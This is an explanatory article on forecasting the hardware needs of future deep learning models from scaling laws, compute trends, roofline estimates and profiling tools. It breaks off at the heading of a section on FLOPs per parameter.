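# Forecasting the Hardware Needs of Future Deep Learning Models from How Their Computation and Memory Scale

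## What is forecast, and the quantities the method uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does a task well, such as translating a sentence, labelling a photograph or continuing a text. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so companies run it on accelerators, which are chips built for the purpose, including graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A hardware forecast for deep learning estimates how many accelerators a future network will need, and how much memory and bandwidth each must have.

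People make such forecasts because hardware takes years to arrive. According to TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach volume production. In July 2026 TSMC told investors that the whole path, including the development of the technology and the product, takes more than five years. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The dashboard also shows that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will be 25 times bigger by the time a data centre sized for today's largest run opens.

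Chip designers have to look further ahead. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), Jeffrey Dean of Google wrote that it takes 18 to 24 months to go from the start of a design to working chips in a data centre, and that the chips must then be used for at least three years to make economic sense. He concluded that designers must predict where machine learning will be two to five years out. Power can take even longer to plan. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a cloud provider had begun planning its electricity supply five or six years earlier.

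Wei said on the same call that he was "very nervous" about investing $52–56 billion in a year on the strength of expected AI demand. He asks his customers and their customers what they will need, but they are all ambitious, and by July he had concluded that "all the truth together is not a truth". Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already committed $125–150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a company goes bankrupt if it buys computing capacity for tenfold yearly growth in revenue and gets fivefold growth.

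Amodei's example starts from revenue. A forecast can instead start by calculating how many chips are needed for a model of a certain size, trained on a certain amount of data and used by a certain number of people. Chip designers, AI companies and energy planners all need such estimates, as do policy analysts, who follow computing capacity as a sign of what AI developers will be able to build. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

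### Where the method came from, and its steps

The method goes back to two papers from Baidu Research. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train networks on increasingly large portions of data. As the amount of data increased, error fell according to a power law, and the model size needed to fit the data also grew predictably. They pointed out that hardware developers could use such curves to work out what their customers would need. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, three of the same researchers, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), projected the models that would reach ambitious accuracy targets in five applications and estimated the arithmetic, memory and time needed to train them.

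Both papers rest on the same bet. Deep learning improves when researchers invent a better network design, and it improves when they make an existing design bigger and feed it more data. Inventions are very hard to predict; growth is not. So the forecaster holds the design fixed and scales it up. The cost of the bet is plain enough in hindsight, because the 2019 formulas describe recurrent networks, which process text one piece after another, and convolutional networks for images, while today's language models are transformers, a different design. The formulas had to change. The procedure did not, and it runs as follows:

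1. Project the size of the future model and of the data that will train it.
2. Apply formulas that turn those sizes into arithmetic operations, memory capacity and bytes moved to and from memory.
3. Compute how long the work takes on one accelerator.
4. Scale up to a cluster that finishes in an acceptable time, allowing for the time that accelerators lose in exchanging data.
5. Add the accelerators that will run the finished model for its users.
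6. State the error, which grows as the formulas reach further beyond the sizes at which anyone measured them.

### Training and serving

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training sample is one sequence of tokens for a language model, or one picture for an image model.

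Training repeats one step many times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction for each of several samples. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers from the errors in those predictions and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Matrix operations make up most of the computation, and for these the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. This is because the computer has to calculate the effect on the error of changing the parameters, and separately the effect of changing the activations, which are the intermediate values passed from layer to layer.

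A batch is the set of samples processed in one step. When many accelerators share a step, each processes part of the batch, called a subbatch. One cluster that Hestness and colleagues modelled in 2019 had 1,024 accelerators, each with a subbatch of 128 samples, which made a batch of 131,072. Subbatch size affects speed a good deal because an accelerator that has fetched a parameter from memory can apply it to every sample in the subbatch.

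Serving means running the finished model for its users. It needs only forward passes, but it continues for as long as people use the model, and its volume depends on how many users there are and how much they ask for. A forecaster can calculate the computation a training run needs once its size is settled, but has no similar formula for the number of users. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The second figure covers experiments as well as final training runs. According to Amodei, a company fixes its total capacity first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research.

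### Four quantities

Hestness and colleagues treat a network as a compute graph, which is a set of operations, such as matrix multiplications, joined by the arrays of numbers that flow between them. In the 2019 paper, they define four quantities on this graph.

Algorithmic FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a model's mathematics requires. Multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the product to a running total counts as two FLOPs. The count excludes instructions for finding memory addresses or managing loops, which are assumed to add at most a constant overhead to each operation. FLOP/s is the number of these arithmetic operations a chip performs per second.

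Memory traffic, which the paper calls "algorithmic bytes accessed", is the number of bytes that the operations must read as inputs and write as outputs. It excludes scratch data inside an operation and the effects of caches, the small, fast memories on the chip.

Memory footprint is the least memory capacity a step needs to run. At any moment, memory must hold the parameters and every array that one operation has produced and a later one still needs. This total changes during the step, and its peak depends on the order in which the operations run. The footprint is the peak under the order that makes it smallest. A parameter that the chip reads once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass adds to the traffic twice but to the footprint only once.

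The last of the four, operational intensity, is FLOPs divided by bytes of traffic. It measures how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves.

Hestness and colleagues chose these quantities because none of them refers to a particular chip. Real running time depends on how the caches are arranged, how the chip addresses memory, and how well programmers have tuned the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations. The researchers judged such factors difficult or impossible to model, and for a chip that nobody has designed yet, these details do not exist. The hardware-independent counts need only one calculation per model, and a forecaster can then apply them to any chip, real or hypothetical. However, the counts are less realistic. A chip whose cache is too small for a large matrix has to fetch parts of it several times, so real memory traffic exceeds the count and estimates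 of running time are too short.

### What "asymptotic" means

The formulas in the second step are asymptotic: they describe a ratio that a family of models approaches as it grows. A simplified model from the 2019 paper shows how this happens. It is a recurrent language model with l layers, each h units wide, and a vocabulary of v words. Its layers hold about 8h²l parameters. A table that converts words into numbers holds another hv, and so does the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible next word. For each token, a parameter in the layers or in the output costs two FLOPs in the forward pass. The table costs none, as the computer merely looks up a row. The forward pass therefore takes 16h²l + 2hv FLOPs per token, for a model of 8h²l + 2hv parameters. With two layers and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ratio develops like this:

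| Width h | Parameters | Forward FLOPs per token | FLOPs per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.16 million | 2.32 million | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 36 million | 52 million | 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 billion | 3.4 billion | 1.89 |
| 100,000 | 162 billion | 322 billion | 1.99 |

In the narrowest model, nearly all the parameters belong to the vocabulary, and half of those are not used in arithmetic, so the ratio is close to 1. The number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width, while the number of other parameters grows only in proportion to it. As the model widens, matrix multiplication in the layers therefore dominates, and the ratio approaches 2, the asymptotic constant.

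Small models therefore give a poor estimate of the constant. Applying the ratio measured at 36 million parameters to the model with 162 billion would underestimate the arithmetic by 27%. In real networks, the ratio also varies with details that the simplified formula ignores, but their effects likewise shrink as the matrices grow.

### From counts to time: the roofline model

An accelerator does arithmetic and moves data at the same time, and whichever takes longer sets the pace. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, turns this into an estimate:

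running time = the larger of (FLOPs ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes of traffic ÷ bytes per second)

Hestness and colleagues applied it to a target chip resembling Nvidia's V100, with a peak of 15.67 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) and a memory bandwidth of 898 gigabytes per second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives the chip's ridge point, 17.4 FLOP per byte, which is the operational intensity at which arithmetic and data movement take equally long. Work of lower intensity leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data. Faster memory would not speed up work above the ridge point, because arithmetic is the limit there.

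A single layer with a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters shows the effect. Each parameter occupies four bytes, so the chip must read 4 megabytes of parameters however many samples it processes, plus 8 kilobytes of inputs and outputs per sample. On the 2019 target chip, one forward pass through the layer takes:

| Subbatch | FLOPs | Traffic | FLOP per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for data | Time per sample |
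|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 4.0 MB | 0.5 | 0.13 µs | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs |
| 38 | 76 million | 4.3 MB | 17.7 | 4.9 µs | 4.8 µs | 0.13 µs |
| 128 | 256 million | 5.0 MB | 51 | 16.3 µs | 5.6 µs | 0.13 µs |

With one sample, the chip spends about 97% of its time waiting for parameters. Processing 38 samples takes hardly longer than processing one, because they all use the same 4 megabytes of parameters. Beyond 38, each additional sample adds its full computing time, so a larger subbatch uses more memory without increasing speed.

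No chip sustains its peak rates. Hestness and colleagues assumed 80% of peak arithmetic and 70% of peak bandwidth, which raises the ridge point to 19.9 FLOP per byte. Doubling the target chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would also raise the ridge point, to about 35 at peak rates. The layer in the example would then need a subbatch of more than 80 samples to keep the chip busy, and a single sample would still take 4.5 microseconds.

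## Projecting the size of the future model and its training data

The formulas for arithmetic and memory require the number of parameters in the future model and the amount of data that will train it. How forecasters estimate these numbers depends on what they already know. If they know how accurate the model must be, they can get both numbers from learning curves, which relate the amount of training data to a model's error. This suits a well-defined task with a measurable error, such as speech recognition. If they know a developer's computation budget, they can divide it between parameters and data, which suits a company planning a particular training run. For the industry as a whole, several years ahead, nobody knows the required accuracy or the budget, so forecasters usually extend the trend in past training runs.

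### Starting from a target accuracy

For their 2017 learning curves, Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset and split it into shards, each about twice as large as the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They trained many versions of a leading model on the smallest shard, varying the number of layers and units, and kept the version with the lowest error on data it had not seen. They used that model's size to estimate which sizes to try on the next shard. They removed techniques such as weight decay, which constrain a model's parameters, to see how large a model each shard needed. They repeated this search on each shard for several tasks and model designs, which is why the experiments took so much GPU time.

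Two power laws describe the results:

error = α · m^β_g

parameters = σ · m^β_p

Here m is the number of training samples, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted for each task. The exponent β_g is negative because error falls as data grows. The closer it is to zero, the more data each improvement requires. The exponent β_p lies between 0.5 and 1, so the size of the best model grows more slowly than the dataset.

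Each point on these curves comes from the best model for that amount of data. On German-to-English translation, two models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, had steeper curves, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, but these levelled off as the models ran out of capacity. The curve through the best models has an exponent of only −0.128 but keeps falling for longer. A forecaster who tested only one small model would overestimate the early gains and then see a limit that a larger model would not have.

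The steepness of the curve depended much more on the task than on the network's design. Two different recurrent designs for predicting words had the same exponent, −0.0656, to within 1%. Better designs and training methods lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Changing the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, reduced the error of the character-level models by about 5%, which at those models' exponent is the same reduction as training on about 1.7 times as much data. However, the best models with the new optimiser needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters, so the projected size of a model is less stable than its projected error. Theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35.

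In 2019, Hestness and colleagues applied the two laws to five tasks. They took their targets from experts and from published estimates of the lowest possible error. For language models, the error measures how poorly the model predicts the next word or character, in nats or bits (units of information). For the other tasks, it is the percentage of wrong outputs.

| Application | Best error then → target | β_g | β_p | Data needed | Parameters needed |
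|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 → 2.48 nats per word | −0.066 | 0.68 | 77 billion words (100×) | 23.8 billion (23×) |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 → 0.70 bits per character | −0.092 | 0.89 | 3.4 trillion characters (971×) | 146 billion (456×) |
| Translation | 28% → 12% | −0.128 | 0.68 | 97.4 billion word pieces (750×) | 18.9 billion (90×) |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% → 4% | −0.291 | 0.54 | 14 billion characters (33×) | 727 million (6.6×) |
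| Image classification | 19.4% → 5% | −0.309 | 0.57 | 103 million images (81×) | 732 million (12×) |

The word models show how the calculation runs. Dividing the error formula at today's accuracy by the same formula at the target removes α and leaves the growth in data:

growth in data = (3.37 ÷ 2.48)^(1/0.066) = 1.36^15.2 ≈ 100

growth in parameters = 100^0.68 ≈ 23

The best word-level language models of the time were trained on 768 million words and had about a billion parameters. Reaching the target would require 77 billion words and about 23 billion parameters.

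The projections in two rows of the table do not follow from the exponents given for them. For character models, the listed exponent of −0.092 gives 836 times the data, while the table's figure of 971 matches an exponent of −0.09. For speech, the formula gives about 20 times the data and 5 times the parameters, which is too far from the table's figures for rounding to explain. Both rows are worth recalculating before reusing the table.

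Language needs far more data than images because its exponents are much smaller. Halving the error takes about nine times the data in image classification and about 36,000 times the data for word models. The word and character projections also extend far beyond the dataset sizes at which the researchers fitted the formula. The largest shard for word models held 40% of the dataset, or about 300 million words, and the target requires 250 times that amount. The largest shard for character models held 4% of the dataset, and the target requires 24,000 times that amount.

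Real learning curves also follow a power law only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With less data, a model only guesses. In the 2017 experiments, image classifiers did no better than chance with fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object. With more data, the curve must eventually flatten above zero error, because some of what a model tries to predict is random and some labels are wrong. Hestness and colleagues never reached that stage on real tasks, but they set their language targets close to the estimated limit on how predictable English text is. The curve should start to flatten there, so the true data requirement is probably higher than the one in the table.

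AI companies still use this kind of measurement. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss is its prediction error. Anthropic followed in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

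A trend in loss can also change abruptly, as OpenAI's figures show. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes under eight months at the new one. Release dates alone are not enough to identify the cause. If OpenAI simply used more computation, a learning curve fitted to its earlier models could still be right. But if it found better methods, reaching the same loss now takes a smaller model or less data, so hardware projections from the old curve are too high.

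### Starting from a compute budget

General-purpose language models have no single target accuracy, so forecasters more often begin with a budget. Training a transformer takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, the total is

C = 6ND

With the same C, we can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so we need to find the combination that gives the lowest loss.

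In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first widely used rule for dividing a compute budget C between model size and training data. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that most of any increase in C should go into size, with the best parameter count growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that both should grow about as the square root of C. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the 2020 law gives a model 29 times larger trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 law gives about a tenfold increase in both.

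DeepMind tested its law at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A forecaster who had relied on the 2020 law would have planned for about four times as much parameter memory as needed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 law's error to the earlier experiments' training schedule, which had not been adjusted to the length of each run.

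The square-root rule follows from the shape of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues described it as

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that no model can remove. The next term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the last is the cost of having too little data. At the best split, shifting a little of the budget from data to parameters lowers one term exactly as much as it raises the other, which happens when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Replacing D with C/6N gives

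N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) · (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

When a and b are equal, the exponent on C is one half. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants from DeepMind's data and found a = 0.348, b = 0.366, A = 482 and B = 2,085. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, these constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is almost the same as Chinchilla's. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which simplifies the calculation to N = √(C/120).

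Learning curves give a different ratio of data to parameters than the 20-to-1 rule because they are used to find the model with the lowest error for a fixed amount of text, however much computation it needs. In the 2019 table, the word model has about three words of training data for each parameter. If it were a transformer that read its 77 billion words once, it would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train. For that much computation, the 20-to-1 rule would prescribe 9.6 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. So a forecaster has to know whether text or computation will be scarce before choosing a law.

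### Why current models depart from the optimal split

The 20-to-1 rule minimises the computation needed for training but doesn't count the computation needed to serve the model. Serving takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, so a smaller model saves computation every time someone uses it.

Suppose a developer expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, a model of 36 billion parameters reaches the same loss as the 72-billion-parameter model if it trains on 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. The comparison is then:

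| Model | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters | 5.8 × 10^23 | 14.5 × 10^23 | 20.2 × 10^23 |
| 36 billion parameters | 7.3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14.5 × 10^23 |

Training costs 26% more, but the total cost falls by 28%. Sardana, Portes and colleagues worked out this trade-off in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023), and found that longer training kept helping in models trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

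Serving hardware can also limit model size directly. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for the training computation available in 2024, and argued that models of that size become easy to serve only with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. If that is right, the forecast is partly circular, because the chips a model needs depend on its size, which developers choose partly to suit the chips they have.

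Sparse models complicate the calculation further. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, determine how much computation it requires, but memory must hold all the parameters. According to a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, about one parameter in eight was active in GPT-4, and about one in thirty is active in Kimi K2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. A forecaster therefore needs both the active and total parameter counts, whereas the older laws use a single count.

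Sparsity also increases the effective compute of a training run, meaning the computation that a dense model, in which every parameter is active, would need to reach the same loss. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates the increase at about threefold when one parameter in eight is active and sixfold when one in thirty is active.

Sparse models seem to need more text per active parameter than dense ones, but outside estimates of how much vary widely. If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the rule becomes

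active parameters = √(C/6r)

and r makes a large difference to both projected sizes:

| Training budget | With r = 20 | With r = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 37 billion active parameters, 4.5 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion, 18 trillion | 370 billion, 45 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion, 58 trillion | 1.2 trillion, 140 trillion |
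| 10^29 FLOP | 29 trillion, 580 trillion | 12 trillion, 1,400 trillion |

The supply of human-written text could limit the token counts in the bottom row. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates the public stock at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens, or 100 to 1,000 trillion. The training datasets of leading language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Under the square-root rule, computation growing fivefold a year would imply only 2.2-fold growth in both data and parameters. The faster growth in data is consistent with a shift towards training relatively smaller models for longer, which uses up text sooner.

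Developers can extend the supply of training data. According to Epoch AI, images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, though nobody knows how much a token of video helps a language model. Developers can also repeat text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, and that the benefit of further repeats eventually fell to zero. Models can also generate training data. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's systems were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, which would add tens of trillions a year.

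A shortage of text reduces the value of additional computation but doesn't eliminate it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* compares a 2026 model with a hypothetical 2028 model that uses 15 times as much training computation. Greater sparsity doubles the gain in effective compute to 30 times. But the 2028 model needs 4.5 times as much text as it has, which reduces the gain to about 20 times, according to a guess in the post. The hardware forecast depends on the 15-fold increase, because the chips must do that work whether or not the data is good enough to justify it.

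### Extrapolating the trend in training computation

Outsiders rarely know a developer's budget several years ahead, so they extend the past trend in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over four years, the low, central and high rates multiply compute by 256, 625 and 1,296.

A forecaster who uses only recent data, because the industry has changed, gets an interval for the growth rate that is too wide to plan around. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the last 27 months of that period alone, the estimate is 4.4-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

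The trend is easier to judge when split into its causes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calculates the compute of the largest future run from spending on the cluster, the FLOP/s each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year, with a cluster costing $200 billion by 2030. Spending levels off at $30 billion in the pessimistic scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the optimistic one, so spending alone accounts for a 33-fold difference between them. Run length is the factor most likely to stop growing. Runs already last months, and *AI in 2030* explains that a developer whose run takes too long risks losing to a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods.

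*AI in 2030* projects that the largest models will take about 10^29 FLOP to train by 2030 if the trend holds. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Reaching 10^29 FLOP would require a 106-fold increase, which would take until the middle of 2029 if compute grows fivefold a year, or until early 2030 if it grows fourfold.

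The record for training compute has grown much more slowly recently. The previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record rose 1.9-fold in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have raised it 6.5-fold. At that pace, it would reach 10^29 FLOP only around 2035. Two models are too few to overturn the trend that Epoch AI fitted to the top five models over several years, and Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its time. Still, 10^29 FLOP by 2030 is not a safe central case for planning.

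More computation does not guarantee a better model either, so the largest run can be a poor guide to what other leading developers need. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In a stronger example, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he counted models that had advanced the frontier among them. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra took more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

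### What closed models leave unknown

Forecasters would find it hard to skip computation and extend the trend in parameter counts directly, because the leading American companies mostly keep those counts secret. Outside analysts can estimate computation more easily, from the number of chips and the length of a run, but this record is also incomplete. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

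Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its training computation, but the answer depends heavily on their assumptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread opened after McCandlish's statement, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives about 650 billion active parameters. The company's statement led him to assume a quarter of the computation, and he also lowered the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 450 billion. The ratio remains a guess, and had he kept it at 120, the estimate would have been 320 billion.

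### Computation after pretraining

The laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pretraining. Developers then post-train their models, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning uses little human text but a lot of computation. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 started from tens of millions of human-written tokens and that the model generated trillions of tokens during it.

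Generating a token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter and training on it takes six more, so each token that a model generates and trains on adds roughly eight FLOPs per active parameter. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Every trillion tokens that the model generates and trains on therefore adds about 9% to the pretraining computation. Grading and simulated environments add more, while tokens in attempts that the developer discards take only the two FLOPs per active parameter. Training time grows by more than the FLOP count implies, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity idle.

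Post-training can even reverse the trend for a while. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argued that market pressure led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without taking the time to scale up its post-training. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once the company had learned how, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only their final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on all research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company's need for chips was growing even as its flagship training run shrank.

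Researchers have not yet found a scaling law for dividing a computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues came closest to a law for reinforcement learning itself in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as computation grew, and they could predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. But the curve's ceiling depended on the training method, so a developer has to fit a new curve for each method.

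Combining a trend in training computation with a scaling law can overstate a model's size. Published totals usually include both pretraining and post-training, but the square-root rule applies only to pretraining computation. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, for example, defines training computation as pretraining plus fine-tuning. If half of GPT-6 Astra's computation went into post-training, applying the rule to the full 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would overstate its active parameters by 41%.

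### Signs that a projection has failed

The clearest sign of a problem is a projection that requires something that does not exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^29 FLOP needs 580 trillion tokens, which is within the upper estimate of human-written public text but nearly six times the lower one. At 120 tokens per parameter, it needs 1,400 trillion, which exceeds even the upper estimate. A forecaster who still expects the run to happen must say where the rest of the text will come from, assume a larger model trained on less text, or move part of the budget to reinforcement learning. The choice affects the hardware forecast, because a larger model needs more memory, while reinforcement learning needs chips that generate text efficiently.

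Money and electricity set similar limits. Epoch AI added up the power that all the training runs in its 2025 scenarios would need in 2030. The total was unreasonably high in both the median and the optimistic case, so the researchers cut their spending assumptions before publishing.

New measurements that stray from a learning curve are harder to interpret. In the 2017 experiments, word models began to do worse than the power law predicted when trained on 10% of the dataset, and character models when trained on 2%. Hestness and colleagues closed much of the gap by adjusting the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. The gap had appeared because the larger models were harder to train, not because the power law had failed. Before giving up on a curve, a forecaster needs to know whether the developers tuned the largest models as carefully as the small ones.

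The next few record training runs will test the trend in computation. Starting from Grok 4, even fourfold yearly growth, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, implies a run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2027, more than eight times the computation of GPT-6 Astra. If the largest known run is still far short of that by then, either growth has slowed or the biggest runs have become secret, and the forecaster will have to find out which before extending the trend.

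## Measuring how computation and memory capacity grow with model size

To estimate hardware needs from a projected number of parameters, a forecaster needs two constants for that kind of model: the FLOPs and the bytes of memory that training requires per parameter. A forecaster can measure them by training small models, or derive them algebraically from the compute graph without running the model. In 2019 the Baidu researchers did both and checked the results against each other.

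### Profiling and symbolic analysis

Hestness and colleagues trained five kinds of model at a range of sizes on Nvidia GPUs, using Google's TensorFlow software and a modified version of its profiler, TFprof. During a training step, TFprof recorded how long each operation took and calculated its FLOPs and bytes from the dimensions of its arrays. The researchers also used TensorFlow's memory allocator to find the peak memory allocated during the step.

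Measuring a single step can give a misleading estimate of how much computation a recurrent network needs. The network repeats its layers for every word or character, and the longest sample in the batch sets the number of repetitions, so a batch of long sentences takes more arithmetic than a batch of short ones. The researchers therefore profiled 100 to 500 randomly chosen steps and averaged the results.

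The researchers also had to decide how to make each model bigger, because the constants depend on that choice. They widened the recurrent networks, since most were already so deep that adding layers no longer improved accuracy. They made the image models, which were ResNets (a common convolutional design), both deeper and wider. Forecasting for a model that grows in some other way requires new measurements.

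Profiling works only for models that fit on the available chips. For larger ones, the researchers used *Catamount*, a Baidu Research tool they released with the 2019 paper. It loads a model's compute graph and names every array dimension, such as layer width or vocabulary size. It then carries the names through the graph, writes a formula for the computation and memory use of each operation, and adds the formulas up to get an expression for the FLOPs, memory traffic or memory footprint of a whole training step. The user can evaluate this expression without a GPU for any dimensions, even those of a 146-billion-parameter model too large for any accelerator of the time.

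Both tools are from an older generation of software. TensorFlow's *Module* documentation now lists TFprof's functions under compatibility with version 1, and Catamount's developers recommended Python 3.6. For current models, PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* does much of what TFprof did. It intercepts the operations of a forward and backward pass and applies a FLOP formula to each. It counts an operation as zero if the operation has no formula and PyTorch cannot break it down into operations that have one, so the total can omit a custom attention kernel without the user noticing. DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, profiles only the forward pass and assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs.

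Other tools need no training run. With Google's JAX software, a user can compile a training step given only the dimensions of its arrays, then get its FLOPs and memory from the compiler. According to JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, these figures may differ from one version to the next. Man, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs*, describe STAGE, the closest current counterpart to Catamount. It assembles a transformer from symbolic templates, divides it among accelerators and lists every operation, which takes under half an hour for 32,000 GPUs. The developers checked its output against records of real runs on up to 128 GPUs. Full simulators also estimate running time. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight for language-model training, five of which, including Calculon and SimuMax, also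 estimate memory.

FLOP counts from different tools can differ by a factor of two. fvcore, a library from Meta, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one FLOP. Its example gives 840 FLOPs for a layer with 84 inputs and 10 outputs, while Hestness and colleagues would count 1,680. Smaller differences come from operations other than matrix multiplication. DeepSpeed includes normalisation and activation functions, while *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated machine-learning research, excludes them and parameter updates.

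### Why FLOPs per parameter settle to a constant

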